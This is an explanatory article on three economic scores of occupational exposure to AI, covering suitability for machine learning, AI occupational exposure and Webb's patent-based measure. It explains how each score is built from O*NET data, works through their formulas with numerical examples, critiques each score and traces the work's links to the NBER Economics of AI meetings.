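# Measures of occupational exposure to AI connected with the NBER Economics of AI meetings

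## What an exposure score measures and where these scores came from

Occupational exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which an occupation's work overlaps with what AI can do. Economists give each occupation a single score and use the scores to study which workers and firms AI is likely to affect. Between 2017 and 2022, a small group of economists and computer scientists built three such scores for the United States. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) introduced "suitability for machine learning" (SML), which is based on human ratings of work activities. *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) based its score on the abilities that jobs require; the 2021 version is called AI occupational exposure (AIOE). *The Impact of Artificial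 Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) measured how much AI patenting is directed at the tasks workers do. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) then applied all three scores to US online job advertisements.

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

The scores share an approach that goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). In it, Autor, Levy and Murnane took what they called a "machine's-eye" view of work. They treated a job as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked whether a computer could perform each one. They concluded that computers replaced people in "routine" tasks, those for which a programmer can write explicit rules, and made people more productive in nonroutine tasks, such as solving new problems. A job often includes both kinds of task. Cash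 machines, for example, took over many of a bank teller's functions, though they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation.

Machine learning made the old line between what computers could and could not do a poor guide. In 2003 Autor and colleagues cited driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check as tasks beyond a computer, because nobody knew how to state the rules. A machine-learning system infers the link between inputs and outputs from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. For that reason, Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected it to affect very different tasks from those that earlier automation had affected. Economists therefore needed a new account of which tasks machines could do, and each of the three scores is an attempt to provide one.

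Using such an account of an occupation's work, the researcher rates each piece for its overlap with AI and averages the ratings, giving more weight to the pieces that matter more in that occupation. The average can hide a lot of variation between tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most occupations contain at least some tasks suitable for machine learning and that few, if any, contain only suitable ones. An occupation with a middling score may consist of middling tasks, or it may mix very suitable tasks with very unsuitable ones. The second kind leaves more room to split up the job and recombine its tasks.

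### O*NET and its three layers

All three teams took the list of job components they needed for averaging from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The department still maintains it, and the August 2026 release brought the number of occupations with data from workers or occupational experts to 912, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). O*NET describes the same job at several levels of detail, and each score starts from a different level.

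Tasks are the most concrete level. Each is a short sentence that belongs to a single occupation. For example, one task for doctors is "Interpret tests to diagnose patient's condition." Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 18,156 tasks across 964 occupations. Webb's score starts from tasks because a computer can compare a sentence that has a verb and an object with the title of a patent.

Detailed work activities are one level above tasks. The guide *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* defines them as specific activities that workers perform in "a small to moderate number of occupations". There were 2,069 of them when Brynjolfsson and colleagues built the SML score, about one for every nine tasks, so rating them takes far less labor than rating tasks. But occupations that share an activity also share its rating, even if workers carry it out under quite different conditions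 in each.

The most abstract level of O*NET consists of 52 abilities, including depth perception, number facility and written comprehension. A report for O*NET describes abilities as lasting attributes of a person's capability for a range of tasks, and sorts them into cognitive, psychomotor, physical and sensory groups. Trained analysts, rather than workers, rate how much each occupation needs each ability, partly out of concern that some workers would inflate their answers to influence decisions about pay or training. Felten, Raj and Seamans based their exposure score on these abilities. Because the same 52 abilities are used for every occupation, two occupations can have different scores only if they need the abilities to different degrees.

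Some of the disagreement between the scores probably comes from this choice. Whether a machine can interpret a medical test is a narrower question than whether AI has advanced in something that written comprehension draws on, and an occupation can score high on one and low on the other.

### Why exposure does not give the direction of the effect

A high score means that AI could do some of an occupation's work, whether or not any firm will use it for that work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that their ratings cover technical feasibility, not the economic, legal, organizational and cultural factors that affect adoption. Webb called his measure a leading indicator of change and noted that it also misses indirect effects, such as the automobile reducing demand for horse breeders, and new tasks that a technology creates.

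Even if firms adopt AI, its effect on jobs can be positive or negative. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) summarize the standard view that tasks a technology performs tend to lose value in the labor market, while tasks that complement it tend to gain value. Most occupations contain both kinds of task, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues called the effects on wages and employment ambiguous.

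Acemoglu and colleagues expressed this ambiguity in a formula. Their unit is the establishment, which in their data means all of one firm's job advertisements in one local labor market. They define an establishment's exposure as the share of its employment, measured before AI improves, in tasks that AI can profitably perform after the improvement. If every establishment uses the same technology, an establishment's exposure equals the average exposure of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. For example, if AI can profitably perform a fifth of accountants' work and none of drivers' work, an office staffed half by accountants and half by drivers has an exposure of 0.10.

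The effect of an advance in AI on the establishment's employment, leaving out the workers it hires to run the AI, is then:

**proportional change in non-AI employment = [−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π] × exposure**

The first term in the brackets, −1, is the displacement effect, which is the fall in labor demand when algorithms take over tasks that workers did. If it were the only term in the brackets, an exposure of 0.10 would cut employment by 10%.

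The remaining term is the productivity effect, the rise in labor demand when cheaper production lets the firm sell more. It has three ingredients:

- π is the average cost saving, in proportion, on the tasks that AI takes over.
- ρ is the pass-through rate, the proportion of a fall in costs that the firm hands on to customers as a lower price.
- ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

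The 1 is subtracted inside the inner parentheses because each unit of output has become cheaper to make, so the firm's total spending on production grows by less than its sales do. In the model, each task receives a fixed share of that spending, and hiring for the tasks left to people rises in proportion to it.

Two hypothetical cases show how much depends on the market the firm sells in. In both, exposure is 0.10 and AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 30%, so the cost per unit of output falls by 3%.

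| | Weaker demand response | Stronger demand response |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of demand (ε) | 3 | 5 |
| Pass-through rate (ρ) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Change in price | −2.4% | −3% |
| Change in sales | +7.2% | +15% |
| Productivity effect (sales growth less the 3% cost saving) | +4.2% | +12% |
| Displacement effect | −10% | −10% |
| Change in non-AI employment | −5.8% | +2% |

The two establishments have identical exposure, but their employment changes in opposite directions. Employment rises only if (ε × ρ − 1) × π is greater than 1. For that to happen in the first market, AI would have to save about 71% on the tasks it takes over, while 25% is enough in the second. If a firm keeps most of the saving, so that ρ is below 1/ε, employment falls however large the saving is.

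This makes precise Bessen's (2018) argument about the role of demand. *Artificial Intelligence, Labor, Productivity, and the Need for Firm-Level Data* (Raj and Seamans 2019) reports Bessen's evidence that computers were associated with falling employment in manufacturing, where firms had largely met demand already, and with growing employment in less saturated industries. An exposure score does not measure how saturated a market is.

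The formula assumes that AI and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, so that whichever is cheaper does all of it, and that AI begins as a small part of the firm's costs. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the same kinds of displacement and productivity effects arise when substitution is easy but imperfect. If AI and people instead complement each other within a task, AI can raise the demand for workers in the tasks where firms use it. The formula also holds other establishments' prices fixed. Some of the extra sales in the right-hand column could come from competitors, who might then cut jobs, so the result for one establishment does not carry over to an occupation or a country. In 2025, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues looked across occupations and found both effects. Demand fell for highly exposed occupations relative to others, but higher productivity raised overall employment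 at the firms, so the net effect was muted.

A more practical obstacle to using the formula for forecasts is that none of the three published scores is a share of work. SML, for example, runs from 1 to 5 and averages 3.47 across occupations. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the scores as stand-ins for exposure and compare establishments by how many standard deviations apart they are. This comparison is enough to study whether more exposed establishments hire less, but it does not give a share of work, such as the 0.10 assumed in the worked cases.

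### The NBER meetings

Much of this work passed through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private US nonprofit that circulates economists' working papers and runs conferences on unfinished research. It held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto in September 2017. According to the introduction to the conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the aim was to set a research agenda for economists who work on AI. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb organized it, and Catherine Tucker had joined them by the following year. The call for papers in NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the tenth annual meeting for September 2026.

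In an account of the third meeting on the blog Digitopoly (2019), an organizer relays the economist Mara Lederman's remark that economists' comparative advantage is in working out how technology changes equilibrium outcomes, not in testing prediction technologies against each other. Exposure scores fit that division of labor awkwardly, because their makers had to judge the technology before they could say anything about the labor market.

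The vacancy study, *AI and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2020), has the firmest connection to the meetings. NBER's programme (*Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020) lists it for September 24, 2020, and NBER issued it as Working Paper 28257. The abstract in NBER's summary of the meeting reported no significant change in total job postings at exposed establishments, but the 2022 version in the *Journal of Labor Economics* reports lower hiring.

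Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock gave the opening talk of the September 2018 meeting, "Machine Learning and Occupational Change", according to NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Judging by the title, they probably discussed SML, but NBER's summary of the meeting has no abstract for the talk. The American Economic Association had published the score that May in volume 108 of its journal *AEA Papers and Proceedings*, a few pages before the first method paper by Felten, Raj and Seamans.

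The AIOE team is connected to the NBER meetings through a chapter that Raj and Seamans wrote for the volume of the 2017 conference. The chapter describes the SML method and their own, which was then forthcoming. That shared volume ties the team more closely to the SML work than any NBER session does. NBER's programmes for 2018 to 2021 and for 2023 list no talk on the AIOE score.

Webb presented his paper in July 2019 at an NBER meeting separate from the Economics of AI meetings, according to NBER's *SI 2019 Conference on Research in Income and Wealth* (2019), and a May 2019 draft is on NBER's conference server. At the Economics of AI meetings of 2019 and 2020, he was a co-author of papers on other subjects, AI regulation and automation in Spanish firms. His January 2020 draft is on the reading list for David Autor's session in NBER's *Young Scholars Workshop on the Economics of Artificial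 Intelligence* (2020), a teaching day held just before the main meeting. It is listed under "Required Reading", but a note beside it marks it as only recommended.

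## Scores built from human ratings: suitability for machine learning and AI occupational exposure

SML and AIOE both rely on crowd workers, people paid online to do small jobs such as answering surveys. For SML, crowd workers rated descriptions of work. For AIOE, they judged which human abilities are related to various uses of AI, a task that requires more knowledge of the technology.

### How the SML score is built

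Brynjolfsson and colleagues started from a rubric of 23 statements about a piece of work. Raters mark each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and higher ratings mean the work is better suited to machine learning. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Tambe (2019) report in *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market?* that the criteria came from interviews with machine-learning experts. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023) list 21 of the statements in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, including "Task feedback (on the success of outputs) is immediate," "The task output is error tolerant" and "Task does not require complex, abstract reasoning." With the rubric, raters don't have to imagine every way someone might automate a task, something Brynjolfsson and colleagues called "daunting."

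The score takes four steps:

1. Raters on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower apply the rubric to each of the 2,069 detailed work activities in O\*NET. Brynjolfsson (2020), in *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, gives the number of raters as ten per activity.
2. The researchers take median ratings and average them into one score per activity. Four of the statements ask whether the work involves text, images or video, speech, or other data. Only the highest of these four ratings enters the average, because work can suit machine learning without involving every kind of data.
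3. Each task takes its score from the activities it is linked to.
4. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the more important ones.

The importance weights in the last step barely change the scores. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, computed SML with and without the weights and found a correlation of 0.986 between the two versions. They dropped the weights because O\*NET has importance ratings for only 659 of the 923 occupations they wanted to score.

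### Why occupations score so close together

The published scores vary much less between occupations than between tasks:

| | Occupations | Tasks | Detailed work activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Lowest | 2.78 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Middle half | 3.40–3.50 | 3.25–3.68 | 3.25–3.70 |
| Highest | 3.90 | 4.48 | 4.48 |

Concierges and mechanical drafters have the highest scores, at 3.9, just ahead of morticians and funeral directors. Credit authorizers and brokerage clerks follow at 3.78. Massage therapists have the lowest score, 2.78, followed by animal scientists (3.09) and archeologists (3.11). Economists, at 3.46, are almost exactly average.

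Occupation scores vary less than task scores mostly because each occupation's score averages about 20 tasks, whose high and low scores largely cancel. If tasks were assigned to occupations at random, the standard deviation of the occupation averages would be about 0.07, which is the standard deviation of the task scores, 0.31, divided by √20. The actual figure is 0.11, so tasks in the same occupation are slightly similar. Comparing the squares of 0.11 and 0.31 suggests that roughly an eighth of the variation in task scores lies between occupations and the rest lies within them.

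That implies a typical standard deviation of about 0.29 within an occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a much larger 0.596. On average, tasks within an occupation cannot vary more than all tasks together, so 0.596 must come from a different calculation and is not comparable with the 0.31 in the table.

### From mixed jobs to job redesign

Because task scores vary within occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that machine learning will lead firms to redesign jobs more than to automate whole ones. They consider a job whose total output is limited by whichever task gets the least input. If a machine can do some of the tasks at almost no cost, every hour a worker spends on them could have gone to the tasks that need a person. A firm that hires people for a fixed mixture of both could raise its profit by regrouping the tasks into new jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore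 use the standard deviation of task scores within an occupation as an indicator of its potential for reorganization.

They also expect a side effect on pay. Machine learning works best where results are easy to measure. If machines take over those tasks, the work left to people will be harder to evaluate, and performance-based pay will become riskier for workers.

The evidence for mixed jobs is weaker than it looks because random error in the ratings would produce a similar pattern. Error spreads out task scores but mostly cancels when the researchers average them over an occupation, so it could account for some of the gap between 0.31 and 0.11.

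The scale also has no threshold above which machine learning can do a task. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Tambe report that no occupation has all its tasks above the 90th percentile of SML, and they use this to argue that whole jobs are safe from automation. The result supports the claim that jobs mix more and less suitable tasks, but it doesn't support their conclusion, because a tenth of tasks lie above that percentile by definition, however capable the technology is.

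### SML and wages

In the 2018 scores, an occupation's SML correlates only weakly with its wage percentile (−0.14) and with the percentile of its total wage bill (0.10). Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this as a sign that machine learning may affect a different part of the labor force than earlier automation did.

This result changed when the team revised the scores. In the 2019 account by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Tambe, lower-wage occupations have clearly higher scores. The fitted line falls by 0.0034 points for each wage percentile, with a t-statistic of 18.5. If the regression has one observation for each of the roughly 950 occupations, that implies a correlation of about −0.5. Later rounds of the project used raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing platform, with better quality control and some refinements to the method. The team doesn't separate the effects of these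 changes. Users of SML should check which version of the scores a study relies on.

### How AIOE is built

The AIOE score starts from a list of things AI can do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, kept a record of progress in different applications of AI. In the *Strategic Management Journal*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, selected the ten applications for which the record showed progress from 2010 onward:

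- abstract strategy games and real-time video games
- image recognition, image generation and visual question answering (recognizing events, relationships and context in a still image)
- reading comprehension, language modeling and translation
- speech recognition and the recognition of instrumental music tracks

According to Steele and Cruz, about 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, 200 for each application, then judged whether the application could be used for each of O\*NET's 52 abilities. Their answers give each application-ability pair a relatedness score between 0 and 1. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten relatedness scores, so an ability with a relatedness of 0.5 to every application has an exposure of 5.

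An occupation's exposure is a weighted average over the abilities:

**AIOE of occupation k = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)**

Here Aⱼ is the exposure of ability j. Lⱼₖ and Iⱼₖ are O\*NET's ratings of how prevalent and how important the ability is in occupation k. Each sum runs over all 52 abilities.

To illustrate the effect of the division, suppose there are only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 6 and finger dexterity with an exposure of 2. A desk job needs a lot of written comprehension and little finger dexterity, while a broader job needs a lot of both.

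| | Desk job | Broader job |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on written comprehension (L × I) | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Weight on finger dexterity (L × I) | 1 × 2 = 2 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Weighted sum of exposures | 6 × 20 + 2 × 2 = 124 | 6 × 20 + 2 × 20 = 160 |
| Sum of weights | 22 | 40 |
| Exposure before standardizing | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The broader job has the larger sum because it needs more abilities. Dividing by the weights corrects for this and puts the desk job ahead. Among real occupations, the correction moves surgeons from third-highest exposure to 387th, slightly below the mean, and physicists from fourth to 61st.

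As a last step, Felten and colleagues average closely related occupations together, leaving 774 occupations, and rescale the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A negative AIOE therefore means below-average exposure. The scores run from −2.67 to 1.53.

### The earlier version

Felten and colleagues (2018) combined the links between applications and abilities with measured progress in AI between 2010 and 2015 to estimate which occupations' descriptions had changed most because of AI. They then checked the estimates against a scheduled update of the descriptions in 2016. In *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019), they named the measure AI occupational impact. Acemoglu and colleagues cite both papers for the measure in their study of job advertisements.

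The 2021 version drops the progress data and counts all ten applications equally. It also adds the division by the sum of weights. The measure is meant to be forward-looking, but it no longer contains any information on how well AI performs, so an ability counts as exposed if people think an application is relevant to it, even if the application works badly.

### Which occupations AIOE ranks highest

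Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries have the highest AIOE scores. Dancers have the lowest, followed by fitness trainers and the helpers of painters and plasterers. Almost all of the top 20 are white-collar occupations, many of which require advanced degrees, and most of the bottom 20 are physically demanding jobs in construction and similar trades. AIOE and SML overlap a little at the extremes. Credit authorizers are near the top on both scores, and plasterers and stucco masons are near the bottom.

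Cognitive abilities account for most of the ranking. Surgeons and slaughterers both need steady hands and dexterity, but surgeons are at the 52nd percentile and slaughterers at the 2nd because surgeons also need abilities such as deductive reasoning and noticing problems. Sensory abilities have the next largest effect. Cognitive abilities make up 80% of those needed by both accountants and mathematical technicians, but accountants are at the 99th percentile and mathematical technicians at the 68th. Most of the accountants' remaining abilities are sensory, while nearly half of the technicians' remaining abilities are physical or psychomotor, which the raters linked less closely to AI.

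Felten and colleagues acknowledge that no clear benchmark exists for validating such a score. They call their comparison of top and bottom occupations a "gut check" and add four quantitative tests:

- The links between applications and abilities stay much the same if they use only respondents with graduate degrees, or only those with degrees in computer science or engineering.
- The scores are similar with other selections of AI applications.
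- Occupations with higher AIOE scores ask for AI skills more often in job advertisements.
- Changes in O\*NET's descriptions make little difference over short and medium periods.

Three of these tests check stability, but a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. The paper attributes the second result to the fact that all ten applications relate most strongly to cognitive and sensory abilities, which also means that the choice of applications adds little to the ranking. The job advertisements are the only outside evidence, and employers might ask for AI skills in analytical jobs even if AI could do little of the work.

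### Can crowd workers judge what AI can do?

Septiandri and colleagues object that crowd workers differ in expertise and cultural background, which can make their ratings inconsistent. This is a smaller problem for SML than it first appears, because its raters mostly answer questions about the work, such as whether feedback is immediate, and the experts who chose the statements supplied the knowledge of machine learning. Experts also validated the rubric, and a team at MIT tried it on a representative set of tasks before the crowd workers used it. Still, few raters can have done more than a handful of the jobs that involve the 2,069 activities.

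AIOE's raters had a harder task, because they had to judge how an application of AI relates to an ability such as inductive reasoning. The test with computer scientists and engineers makes it unlikely that ignorance of computing drives the results. But it doesn't show that the experts were right, since nobody has much practice in judging how software that plays video games relates to depth perception.

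Some of SML's odder results may come from the way it combines the statements. Concierges tie for first place even though much of their work is talking to guests, and Septiandri and colleagues point out that only one statement in the rubric is about interpersonal interaction. With the four data questions counted as one, the score averages 20 ratings, so a task that drops from 5 to 1 on a single statement loses only 0.2 points. Yet some statements look more like requirements than points to add up. For example, a system can't learn a task from information that no computer records, however routine the task is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried Boolean combinations of the ratings (rules built from "and" and "or") in an unpublished companion paper, but the score they published in 2018 is the simple average.

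### Can abilities stand in for tasks?

Ability-based scores don't distinguish well between easy and hard uses of the same ability. Septiandri and colleagues give the example of information ordering, which a database designer uses to structure complex data and a librarian uses to file things alphabetically. A machine could have done the filing long before it could design the database, but the ability has the same exposure score in both jobs.

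The weights may even push the score in the wrong direction. Felten and colleagues use O\*NET's "level" rating, which they call prevalence. It is higher when a job needs a more advanced degree of an ability, and the formula gives that ability more weight. A job that needs a more advanced degree of an exposed ability therefore gets a higher AIOE score, although that degree should be harder for AI to reach. Felten and colleagues report that the scores are largely consistent if they use importance alone, so removing the level rating would change little. The weights would still not account for difficulty, because importance doesn't measure it either.

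The formula also adds up the applications as if each affected an ability independently. However, a system that combines speech recognition, translation and language modeling may be able to do work that none of the three can do alone. Felten and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that modeling all the possible interactions would be infeasible.

### Substitution and complementarity

Felten and colleagues designed AIOE to be neutral about whether AI replaces workers or complements them. They see this as an advantage for researchers studying when each happens. They contrast AIOE with SML, which they group with measures of how likely workers are to be replaced. This overstates the difference, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave open whether jobs are lost or gained.

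Because the score is neutral about whether employment will rise or fall, no change in employment could contradict it. Its validity therefore depends more on the judgments used to build it.

### Ratings that go out of date

The SML rubric reflects machine learning as it was around 2017. A task loses points if it needs long-term planning, abstract reasoning or wide-ranging conversation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also treated extensive physical activity as an obstacle. High stakes also lower the score, an assumption Steele and Cruz contrast with those of more recent measures.

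Generative AI has made some of these judgments outdated. Steele and Cruz analyzed about 1.9 million queries to Anthropic's AI model Claude from one week in August 2025 and found heavy use for teaching, consulting and advising. They think this challenges an assumption they find in SML, that people have an inherent advantage over machines in interpersonal work. It does so only partly, because people more often used Claude to help with these activities than to do them on their behalf, and they made little use of it for caring for others or negotiating.

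Brynjolfsson and colleagues said that the rubric would need updating as machine learning advanced. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to write similar rubrics for other technologies, such as robotics, according to its project page, *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*. Each new rubric would require new ratings for about 2,000 activities.

AIOE has been easier to adapt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's record of AI progress became less active after 2017, but AIOE's ten applications already included language modeling and image generation. *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) uses the method to assess exposure to these two. This only requires changing how much each application counts toward an ability's exposure, so occupations do not need to be rated again. However, the links between applications and abilities still come from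 a survey that predates ChatGPT, which limits what the update can add.

Septiandri and colleagues consider it a basic flaw of both scores that the labeling was done only once. They give the example of a copywriter, whose exposure to AI has changed drastically as language models have improved, while a fixed set of ratings would stay the same. They prefer to measure exposure from patents, which inventors keep filing as the technology develops. Webb had already used patents in place of human raters.

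## A score built from patent text: Michael Webb's measure

Patents are a public record of what inventors think a technology can do. Webb uses a computer to compare the wording of AI patents with that of O\*NET's tasks, so an occupation scores high if many patents describe the things its workers do. Nobody has to rate the tasks, but the researcher still has to decide which patents and which words to count.

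### From patent titles to a score

No patent classification code corresponds to AI, so Webb searches Google's patent database for titles and abstracts that contain certain phrases. The May 2019 draft uses six phrases, including "neural network," "deep learning" and "reinforcement learning," and the January 2020 version uses four. The 2019 search found 16,485 AI patents, and similar searches found about 114,000 patents for robots and 1.37 million for software.

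He then keeps only the titles. A title usually states what an invention is for, while the abstract and claims are full of technical detail about how it works. A dependency parser, a program that identifies grammatical relations between words, finds each verb in a title and its direct object. For example, "Method for diagnosing diseases" becomes the pair (diagnose, disease). Many titles, such as "Methods and apparatus for reinforcement learning," contain no such pair, and the 16,485 AI patents yield only 8,264 pairs.

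The nouns in these pairs often differ from O\*NET's, which are quite general. If a task mentions animals and a patent mentions mammals, a thesaurus won't match the two words, because they aren't synonyms. Webb therefore uses WordNet, a Princeton University database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of concepts. In WordNet, an economist is a kind of social scientist, which is a kind of scientist, and so on up to "entity."

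Webb replaces each noun with its category at level 3 of the hierarchy, where higher numbers mean narrower categories. Broad categories group unlike things together, while narrow ones exclude general words such as "animal", and at level 5 he would lose more than a quarter of O\*NET's verb-noun pairs. Levels 2, 4 and 5 give qualitatively similar results. He leaves the verbs unchanged, so "detect" never matches "diagnose."

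The relative frequency of a pair is the number of times it occurs in AI titles, divided by the number of all pairs in AI titles. The parser also extracts pairs from O\*NET's task descriptions, and each of these takes the relative frequency of the matching pair. The occupation's score is the weighted average over its pairs:

**Webb score of occupation i = Σₖ (wₖᵢ × Rₖ) ÷ Σₖ (wₖᵢ × nₖ)**

Here wₖᵢ is the weight of task k in occupation i, an average of O\*NET's ratings of the task's frequency, importance and relevance. Rₖ is the sum of the relative frequencies of the task's pairs, and nₖ is the number of those pairs. Both outer sums run over all tasks in the occupation.

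### A worked example

Webb illustrates the method with precision agriculture technicians, who use geospatial data and sensors to help manage farmland. O\*NET lists 22 tasks for them, and he shows six:

| Task (shortened) | Weight (w) | Pairs, with relative frequency in % | w × R | w × n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop soil sampling grids or identify sampling sites | 0.050 | develop grid 0.050; identify site 0.234; test characteristic 0.084 | 0.018 | 0.150 |
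| Document and maintain records | 0.049 | maintain record 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| Analyze geospatial data to determine implications for farming | 0.048 | analyze datum 0.469; determine implication 0.837 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Apply information to reduce environmental impacts | 0.048 | apply information 0.000; reduce impact 0.151 | 0.007 | 0.096 |
| Install, calibrate, or maintain sensors | 0.045 | maintain sensor 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
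| Identify areas that need pesticide | 0.038 | identify area 0.234; analyze datum 0.469; determine movement 0.502 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Sum | 0.278 | | 0.134 | 0.550 |

Dividing 0.134 by 0.550 gives about 0.24%, so on average a pair from these tasks matches roughly one in 400 of the pairs in AI patent titles. This score is partial because the other 16 tasks carry almost three-quarters of the occupation's weight.

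The score in this example also depends heavily on O\*NET's phrasing. The first two tasks have nearly the same weight, but the first counts three times as much in the average because its description contains three pairs. In the fifth task, the parser extracted "maintain sensor" but missed "install" and "calibrate," which have the same object.

Some of the frequencies are based on very few patents. For example, 0.050% of 8,264 pairs is about four pairs. Webb also leaves out the rarest pairs to save computation, so a frequency of zero can mean few matching patents rather than none. He reports that the cutoff doesn't affect his results.

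### Tests on robots and software

In 2019, Webb checked the method against a detailed manual study of lawyers' work by Dana Remus and Frank Levy. His scores matched the study's classification of tasks as exposed or not exposed for 95.4% of the work, weighted by the time lawyers spend on each task. That check covered only one occupation, but the January 2020 version adds a much broader test of whether occupations exposed to robots and software declined between 1980 and 2010.

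The test compares occupations within the same industry, such as welders and other workers in car manufacturing. The general decline of manufacturing therefore can't produce the result. Webb finds that more exposed occupations did worse for both technologies. The ranges below cover different sets of controls:

| Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure | Share of industry employment | Wages |
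|---|---|---|
| Robots | 9–18% lower | 8–14% lower |
| Software | 7–11% lower | 2–6% lower |

The controls account for other changes of the period, such as how easily firms could move the work abroad. They also cover education, because Americans became better educated over these decades, and occupations that relied on less-educated workers may have shrunk for lack of applicants. Controls for an occupation's initial wage account for the decline of middle-wage work for reasons other than automation. Webb doesn't call the estimates causal, because he could control only for the alternative explanations he could measure. For example, inventors may have concentrated on jobs that were already becoming expensive to fill.

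Septiandri and colleagues repeated Webb's analysis with a different way of matching patents to tasks. Their software results resemble his, but their robot results are less stable. The estimated difference in employment ranges from +18% to -9%, and it is negative only in the versions that control for education. They attribute Webb's larger declines to false matches. That explanation is doubtful, since random false matches would normally make the estimates smaller by obscuring the difference between exposed and unexposed occupations.

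Other work also suggests that overlap between patents and tasks is a sign of substitution. In *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2022) compared tasks with breakthrough patents of all kinds from 1850 to 2010, using a similarity measure that accounts for synonyms. Employment and wages tended to fall in occupations whose tasks resembled the new patents. In earnings records that start in the early 1990s, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a drop of about 2% in a worker's earnings over the next five years. Earnings rose when the breakthroughs in a worker's industry had little in common with the worker's tasks.

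Webb's robot score also agrees with newer measures. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between the score and a new index of robot exposure across 332 occupations.

### Which occupations AI patents match

Robot exposure is highest in low-wage occupations and software exposure in middle-wage ones. AI exposure rises with pay and peaks near the 90th percentile of occupational wages. Webb gives high AI exposure scores to clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers and optometrists. In the May 2019 draft, power plant operators, credit analysts and astronomers also had high scores, while chief executives, university professors, baristas and home health aides had low ones.

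The most frequent verbs in AI patent titles help explain this. They include "recognize," "predict," "detect" and "classify," which describe work that involves reading images, signals or records. Few titles describe dealing with people. The score therefore differs from AIOE, which, as Septiandri and colleagues point out, puts teachers and chief executives among the highly exposed.

Webb's score also differs from more recent measures. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, compared six exposure measures statistically to see which reflect the same underlying quantity. Four measures based on language models and the index by Felten and colleagues passed, but Webb's score did not. Researchers therefore can't use it as a substitute for the others. The result doesn't show that the score is wrong, because Webb was measuring an earlier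 kind of machine learning and four of the five measures that passed concern language models.

Muro, Whiton and Maxim brought the score to the public in *What jobs are affected by AI?* (2019), a report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The report found that better-paid and better-educated workers were most exposed, whereas earlier studies of automation, including Brookings' own, had found that low-wage workers were. It repeats Webb's caution that exposure may lead to replacement, assistance or entirely new work.

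Brookings reports that people with bachelor's degrees are more than five times as exposed as people with only a high school degree. This ratio is hard to interpret because Brookings standardized the scores so that zero means average exposure, and ratios on such a scale depend on where the zero is. For example, group averages of 0.5 and 0.1 have a ratio of 5, but adding 1 to every score would reduce the ratio to about 1.4 without changing anything about the jobs.

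### The projection for wage inequality

In the January 2020 version, Webb projects AI's effect on wages by assuming that they will respond to AI exposure as he found they responded to exposure to robots or software. The 90:10 ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, would fall by 4% if AI acts like software and by 9% if it acts like robots. The top 1% would be unaffected.

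The calculation shows inequality falling because it assumes that AI exposure lowers wages, and the exposure scores affect how much it falls. Exposure is highest near the 90th wage percentile, so under this assumption high wages fall most and the gap narrows. If AI mostly made exposed workers more productive and raised their pay, the same calculation would show inequality rising.

Webb had given reasons to doubt this assumption. In the May 2019 draft, which doesn't include the projection, he wrote that there is "probably no simple mapping" from a new capability to its economic outcome. He also thought that astronomers scored high because AI is useful to them as a tool. The projection is best read as a calculation of what would happen if AI repeated the history of software or robots.

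### What patent titles miss

Patents record inventions, not whether firms have adopted them. The test on robots and software partly addresses this limitation, because patents for those technologies matched occupations that later shrank. But Septiandri and colleagues note that companies take out some patents only to block competitors or defend themselves, and keep other inventions secret. Patenting rates also differ between industries. An occupation could therefore have a low score because the firms that automate its work rarely patent.

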